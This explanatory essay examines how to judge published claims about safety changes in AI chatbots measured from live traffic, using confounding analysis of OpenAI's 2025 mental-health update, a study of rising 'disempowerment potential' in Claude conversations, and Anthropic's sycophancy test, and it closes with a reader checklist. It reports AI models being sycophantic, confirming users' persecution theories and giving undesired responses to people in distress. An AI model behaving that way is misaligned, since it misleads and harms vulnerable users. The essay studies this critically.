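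*A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference* (Chou, Alexandre and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI agent developed at Netflix on the LaLonde data, disguised so that the underlying language model could not recall the published answer. The median error was 19% with the CPS comparison group and 52% with the PSID. The agent's automatic review rejected the PSID estimate in 19 of 20 runs because the groups overlapped so poorly. Checking overlap is a useful safeguard, but it cannot detect a hidden confounder.

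### The Facebook advertising experiments

LaLonde's comparison groups came from different surveys and contained at most 16,000 people. Facebook's advertising data resemble a deployment log more closely, because one company records the behaviour of millions of users and its software influences who receives the treatment.

Facebook lets advertisers withhold a campaign from a random control group. Only some of the users eligible to see the ads do see them, depending on how often they visit and on an auction that favours people likely to respond. Researchers can therefore estimate the campaign's effect without the control group, by comparing eligible users who saw the ads with those who did not and adjusting for recorded differences. They can then check the estimate against the experiment. In 2018, Gordon and colleagues did this for 15 campaigns with 500 million user records. In half of the campaigns,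 the estimated increase in purchases was off by a factor of three across all methods.

The researchers also calculated how much a missing variable would have to explain to remove the error. For some campaigns, it would have to explain more than all the recorded variables combined.

Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, tested whether better methods and data would help, using 663 experiments. They had more than 5,000 recorded features per user, including earlier purchases and Facebook's own predictions of who would respond. They used deep learning to fit both a matching method and double machine learning, the doubly robust approach described earlier. Lift is the percentage by which the ads raised the rate of an action among people who saw them.

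| Median lift | Experiment | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early actions, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Intermediate actions, such as adding to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Purchases and other final actions | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Adjustment with double machine learning gave an estimate closer to the experimental result than the raw comparison did in about four fifths of cases, and removed at least half of the error in 52% to 66% of them, depending on the type of action. But even where the experiment had found a clear effect, the adjusted estimate differed significantly from the experimental one in 75% of cases.

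Estimates were more accurate when campaigns targeted new customers rather than people who had already dealt with the advertiser, and when few people would have bought without the ad. They also improved with more users, better predictions of who would see the ad, and a smaller share of users who saw it, since a large pool of unexposed users makes it easier to find good comparisons. None of these conditions made the methods reliable.

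Gordon and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to the data. Who sees an ad depends on the state of each auction at that moment, which advertising platforms generally do not store. A company that routes requests between models could avoid this problem by logging everything the router uses. Such logging would not help when users choose the version themselves for reasons that no system records.

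These results are a strong reason to doubt estimates of effects on downstream outcomes, such as ratings or later harm, that adjust for user characteristics. They are a weaker reason to doubt estimates of the effect on responses, because adjusting for the full context is enough to remove confounding there.

### Comparisons for language models

A few studies have checked offline estimates for language models against real users, though mostly for outcomes other than safety. In the image-generation experiment by Jahani and colleagues, for example, replaying old prompts captured only about half of the improvement.

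In *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, Persson (2026) examined whether a language model's judgements can replace people's, using headline experiments from the news site Upworthy, where the true effects on readers are known. The model's raw judgements recovered only 39% of the human effect. Calibrating them against human outcomes closed the gap, but this works only if the calibrated judgements capture every way in which the treatment affects people. A company could use a small rollout for this calibration, but would have to recheck it whenever the new version differs in a way the earlier data did not cover.

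*From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* compares offline predictions of engagement with the results of later A/B tests. The developers fixed the predictions before any user in the test saw the new version, so they could not adjust the predictions to fit the results. Their method beat the best of five other offline evaluators in use by 25.7 points on the F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy. However, engagement can be a very poor measure of users' interests, as the GPT-4o update showed.

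Personalisation may also make offline results differ from live ones. *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025) reports an experiment in which 800 people asked ChatGPT and Gemini benchmark questions from their own accounts. The answers varied more than the same models' answers without any user history. The study did not compare two versions of either model, so it does not show whether personalisation changes the estimated effect of an update.

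None of these studies compares a log-based estimate of safety training with a randomised rollout, and Jin and Syrgkanis list pairing real deployment logs with live trials as future work. A company could do this by copying the Facebook design. It would offer the new version to a random half of its users and, within that half, compare those who accepted with those who declined. In the earlier example, users who accepted had a harmful-response rate 0.30 percentage points higher than users who declined, while the experiment showed that the new version had lowered their rate by 0.61 points. If the log holds the full context, adjusting for that context should change the estimate from a 0.30-point increase to a 0.61-point decrease. Any remaining gap, beyond sampling error, would measure how wrong the company's log-based estimates can be when no experiment is available.

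## Judging published claims about safety changes in live traffic

A company can combine its logs with an experiment, but outside readers usually have only the company's summary of what changed. Three recent claims show how much such a summary can support. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that an update reduced undesired responses to people in distress by 65% to 80%. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found that conversations in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions became more common during 2025. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship advice.

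| | OpenAI, undesired responses | Sharma and colleagues, disempowerment | Anthropic, sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | GPT-5 of 15 August and of 3 October 2025 | Months, with all Claude models together | Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 |
| Conversations | Live traffic, with no dates or sample sizes | Over 500,000 that users rated, late 2024 to late 2025 | Rated conversations in which earlier models were sycophantic |
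| Grading | Compliance with OpenAI's guidelines | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Same contexts for both versions | Unclear | No | Yes |
| Effect of the version on responses | Not identified from what OpenAI published | Not identified | Identified for the test contexts |

### OpenAI's October 2025 update

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to signs of psychosis, suicidal thinking and emotional dependence. More than 170 clinicians helped by writing ideal answers, rating responses or giving advice. OpenAI published three kinds of evidence.

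| | Psychosis and mania | Self-harm and suicide | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all messages | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Fall in undesired responses, live traffic | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| Undesired responses on hard test cases, August and October versions | 73% and 8% | 23% and 9% | 50% and 3% |
| Fall compared with GPT-4o, as rated by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |

Besides changing the model, OpenAI expanded access to crisis hotlines, routed sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones and added reminders to take breaks. Its figure for self-harm explicitly covers "additional safeguards" as well as the improved model.

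If OpenAI compared traffic from before and after the update, the date affects the model version (T), the other safeguards and the mix of conversations. The graph then has arrows from the version and the context (X) to the response (M), T → M and X → M. It also has T ↔ X because the date affects the mix of conversations, and T ↔ M because the date affects the safeguards. T → M and T ↔ M form a bow arc, so the effect of the training is not identified. If T is instead the whole served system, including the safeguards, T ↔ M disappears, and adjusting for the full context would identify the effect of changing the whole system. OpenAI does not mention such an adjustment. But "in recent production traffic" could also mean that OpenAI ran the August version on recent conversations, which would hold the contexts fixed.

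The other safeguards are the most plausible hidden confounder, and they probably make the training look more effective than it was. Routing could have the same effect if a different model took over the hardest conversations and OpenAI counted only the default model's responses. Some users who wanted an affectionate companion may also have moved to an older model, so the remaining conversations would be milder.

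A change in users alone is unlikely to explain a 65% fall, which has an E-value of about 5.2. Suppose the August version responded badly in 40% of acute conversations and 5% of milder ones, and 30% of conversations were acute. Its overall rate of bad responses would be 15.5%. For the same model's rate to fall by 65%, to 5.4%, the acute share would have to drop from 30% to about 1% within weeks.

A change in measurement could more easily produce a large fall in the undesired rate. OpenAI warns that small differences in method can matter a lot when cases are this rare, and that it has to accept some false positives to detect enough real cases. If a revised detector flagged twice as many conversations, and the extra ones were all harmless, the rate would halve. OpenAI does not say whether it used the same detector for both versions.

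The hard test cases avoid most of these problems because both versions were tested on the same cases. OpenAI built these cases around conversations its existing models handled badly, according to *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), so the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. The rates are good evidence that the October version improved on known failures, but they do not measure how much it improved overall.

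The clinicians' ratings are a useful check on the automated grading because OpenAI used the same guidelines to teach the model and to measure it. But the clinicians compared the update with GPT-4o instead of the August version, so their ratings are not a direct test of the 65% figure. They also agreed on only 71% to 77% of responses. If they err independently and are equally likely to misjudge good and bad responses, 74% agreement implies an error in about 15% of ratings. A true fall in bad responses from 40% to 10% would then appear as a fall from 43% to 22%, so the clinicians' figures may understate the improvement.

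Together, these results make it likely that ChatGPT's responses improved substantially. They do not show that training alone reduced undesired responses by 65% to 80%, or that fewer users came to harm. The newsletter Platformer expressed hope at the time that OpenAI would later publish data on whether its changes had made the harms it tracks less common.

### What live experiments added

A randomised comparison of the August and October versions would have settled how the change affected responses. OpenAI published results of this kind for its next release in the *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), which gives the direction of each result but no rates.

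| GPT-5.1 Instant compared with the October version | Hard test cases | A/B test |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | Slightly worse | Slightly better, low confidence |
| Emotional reliance | Slightly worse | Worse, low confidence |
| Self-harm and suicide | No direct comparison in the text | Neutral, low confidence |

OpenAI adds that GPT-5.1 Instant still did better than the August version on emotional reliance in live measurements. This indirectly supports the October claim, but the comparison has the usual problems of a before-and-after study unless both versions were tested in the same experiment.

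The low confidence is unsurprising. Suppose 0.01% of messages show signs of psychosis or mania, and the old version gives an undesired response to 10% of them and the new one to 3.5%. Detecting this 65% fall would take about 2.5 million independent messages per arm, which would produce about 25 undesired responses from the old version and nine from the new one. Detecting a further 20% fall, to 2.8%, would take about 100 million messages per arm.

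Offline tests and live experiments can also give different results. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card for an August 2026 update, compares GPT-5.6 Sol with the previous default model in long conversations with simulated, adversarial users. The share of responses that violated the self-harm policy rose from 3.3% to 9.9%. Yet OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses during its online experiment, and said it would investigate the difference.

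The simulated users may have been unusually hard to handle, or the live experiment may have been too small. A live test needs about eight undesired responses in the old arm to have a good chance of detecting a tripling, and about 78 to have the same chance of detecting a 50% increase. OpenAI reports neither the number of incidents nor a confidence interval, so readers cannot tell how large an increase the experiment would have missed.

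### Rising disempowerment in Claude conversations

Sharma and colleagues measure "disempowerment potential". A conversation has this potential if Claude might lead users to false beliefs, replace their moral judgements with its own or take over decisions that should reflect their values. Examples include Claude confirming a user's theory of persecution and writing a breakup message that the user sends unchanged.

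The study's best-known sample, 1.5 million conversations, covers only 12 to 19 December 2025, which is too short a period to show a trend. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations only for a limited time, so the researchers studied change over time in conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. The share of these with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025.

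The researchers explicitly decline to attribute the increase to any model, although Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 had come out shortly before. They point out that the increase was spread over several months instead of being a jump at the release, and Anthropic says in its summary that it cannot pinpoint the cause. Anthropic adds that sycophancy, the most common way Claude distorted beliefs, has been declining across model generations.

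The graph shows why this caution is right. The date influences the version, the users and what they ask, so the graph includes T ↔ X. The sample includes only rated conversations, so the analyst also conditions on S = 1, and S depends on both the user and the response. Conversations with disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs up than others, which suggests such responses may affect whether people rate a conversation.

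The label is also a problem because it partly describes the user. A conversation is labeled severe for action distortion if the user "outsources many decisions and actions across domains". The hidden user state therefore affects the label directly, and the graph needs the edge T ↔ M even if the log contains every word of the conversation. If users came to trust Claude more, the measured rate could rise without any change in how the model responds to a given message.

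The researchers checked whether the topics had changed. Risky topics, such as relationships, did become more common, but the rate also rose within those topics, so a shift between topics can't be the whole explanation. The rise within topics could still come from changes in what users say, since people who ask about relationships may have begun to bring more serious problems or to describe them more openly.

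Changes in who gives feedback are perhaps the most plausible hidden confounder, and they would probably make newer models look worse. Sharma and colleagues suggest that better models receive fewer complaints about basic mistakes, so disempowering conversations make up a larger share of the ratings. Suppose 1,000 rated conversations include 500 complaints about basic mistakes and 25 cases of disempowerment potential, or 2.5%. If those complaints fell by half and nothing else changed, the rate would rise to 3.3%. Even if the complaints disappeared entirely, the rate would only double, to 5%.

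Grading errors matter less for the trend, because the same classifier graded the whole period. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, but that is a lenient test when the result depends on the line between mild and moderate. In the December sample, mild reality distortion was about three and a half times as common as moderate and severe distortion combined, so moving one in ten mild cases up a level would raise the share rated moderate or severe by about a third. Such errors could create a false trend if newer models wrote in a style that the classifier judged more harshly.

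Anthropic still has the rated conversations, so it could replay them to separate the effects of changes in the models from those of changes in the users. An older model and Sonnet 4 could both answer the same contexts from early 2025, then do the same for late 2025. The grader would have to judge only the new response, and the researchers already used this kind of grading in a separate experiment on preference models. Replay would still leave out people who never rate conversations. Anthropic also recommends user interviews, studies of several sessions and randomised trials.

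### How different the prompts can be

Both of these claims depend on how much conversations change over time. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* measured such changes in 479,000 English-language opening prompts from WildChat, written between April 2023 and May 2024. It used MAUVE, a score that compares the embeddings of two sets of text. A score near 1 means the sets are similar, and a score near 0 means they are very different.

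The study also tested whether the differences affected how models performed after fine-tuning. It fine-tuned small models on one set of prompts, then had GPT-4o compare each model's answers with those of the same base model fine-tuned on prompts from the test setting.

| Sets of prompts | Average MAUVE | Model trained elsewhere lost | Model trained elsewhere won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random samples | 0.96 | | |
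| Different user groups | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Earlier and later periods | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| Different places | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

The user groups differ in how early people began using the service and how many prompts they sent per day. Prompts also differed more the further apart in time they were sent, and in a small qualitative check, later prompts tended to be longer and more detailed. Sharma and colleagues' comparison across a year is therefore more exposed to this change than OpenAI's comparison across several weeks.

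Prompts from places such as Paris, Tokyo and California had almost nothing in common by this measure. If a company releases a new version region by region, a raw comparison between regions could therefore be badly confounded. Part of the difference may come from language or from a few heavy users who sent many copies of one template.

These scores measure how much prompts differ, not how much riskier they become, so they cannot be converted into a bias in percentage points. The two columns of results also do not follow the MAUVE scores closely. Prompts were more similar across user groups than across time periods, yet the models lost far more often in the user-group comparison, partly because the competing models in the time comparison had overlapping training data. The study also removed toxic conversations, which include many of the prompts that matter most for safety.

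A small shift in traffic can reverse a result, as the growth in adversarial traffic did in the worked example that introduced confounding. The other 90% of traffic in that example could have stayed the same, so a measure of overall similarity might barely have changed. To rule out such a shift, a company should compare how often each version receives risky requests, instead of relying on the similarity of all prompts.

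### Fixed contexts that are not typical

Anthropic's sycophancy claim rests on a test that avoids confounding by users. The company found sycophancy in 25% of relationship conversations in March and April 2026, compared with 9% of all conversations seeking personal guidance. It then trained Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview on invented relationship scenarios. It tested them by having them continue, from partway through, real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic.

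This is a form of replay, so it identifies the effect of the release on the next response for those contexts. Anthropic notes that many things change between model generations, so it cannot say how much of the improvement came from the new training data. Comparing Opus 4.7 with a copy trained without those data would answer that question.

The choice of contexts limits what we can conclude from the halving. Suppose half of all contexts are one-sided complaints and half are requests for praise. The old model is sycophantic in 20% of the complaints and 2% of the requests, and the new model's rates are reversed, so both average 11%. A test set built from the old model's failures would be about 91% complaints. If both models generated new responses to that test set, the old model would be sycophantic in 18% of them and the new one in 4%. Sycophancy would appear to fall by 80%, even though the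 average rate across all contexts had not changed.

This is an extreme case, and Anthropic saw lower sycophancy on every guidance topic it tested. The bias would also be smaller if the failures came mostly from models other than Opus 4.6. The test may understate the improvement, since models tend to stay consistent with the sycophantic answers already in the conversation. But the 25% and the halving come from different samples, so the live rate did not necessarily fall to 12.5%. Replaying both models on a random sample of relationship conversations would give a better estimate.

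Some claims are not based on live traffic. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses to suicide and self-harm cases "improved by 50%" in long conversations that OpenAI designed to imitate high-risk situations. This is hard to interpret without the starting rate, because a rise from 60% to 90% would remove three quarters of the failures, while a rise from 40% to 60% would remove one third.

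The same update introduced safety summaries, short notes about the user's earlier conversations that the model can read when it detects a serious risk. OpenAI keeps these summaries only for a limited time. A log without them would have the same gap as one without the memory of earlier chats.

### A checklist for readers

1. **What changed?** Check whether the comparison isolates the training or also includes new prompts, filters, routing and product features, some of which may have changed silently.
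2. **Which conversations?** Look for the dates, the sample sizes and the people missing from the data, such as users who never give feedback.
3. **Did both versions answer the same contexts?** If not, look for an adjustment that uses the full context. Topic labels are seldom enough.
4. **How did the company choose the contexts?** Past failures show whether known problems improved, but only a representative sample shows how common they are.
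5. **What did the grader measure?** The grader should judge the response separately from the user's behaviour, by the same standard for every version, and people should check a sample.
6. **How many incidents were there?** A percentage needs a starting rate and a confidence interval. "No increase" means little if the test could have missed a large one.
7. **What else could explain the result?** Name the most likely hidden difference, work out which way it pushes the estimate and compare the result with ordinary variation between weeks without a release.
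8. **What would settle it?** For responses to given contexts, ask for a replay of both versions. For effects on users, ask for a randomised rollout.
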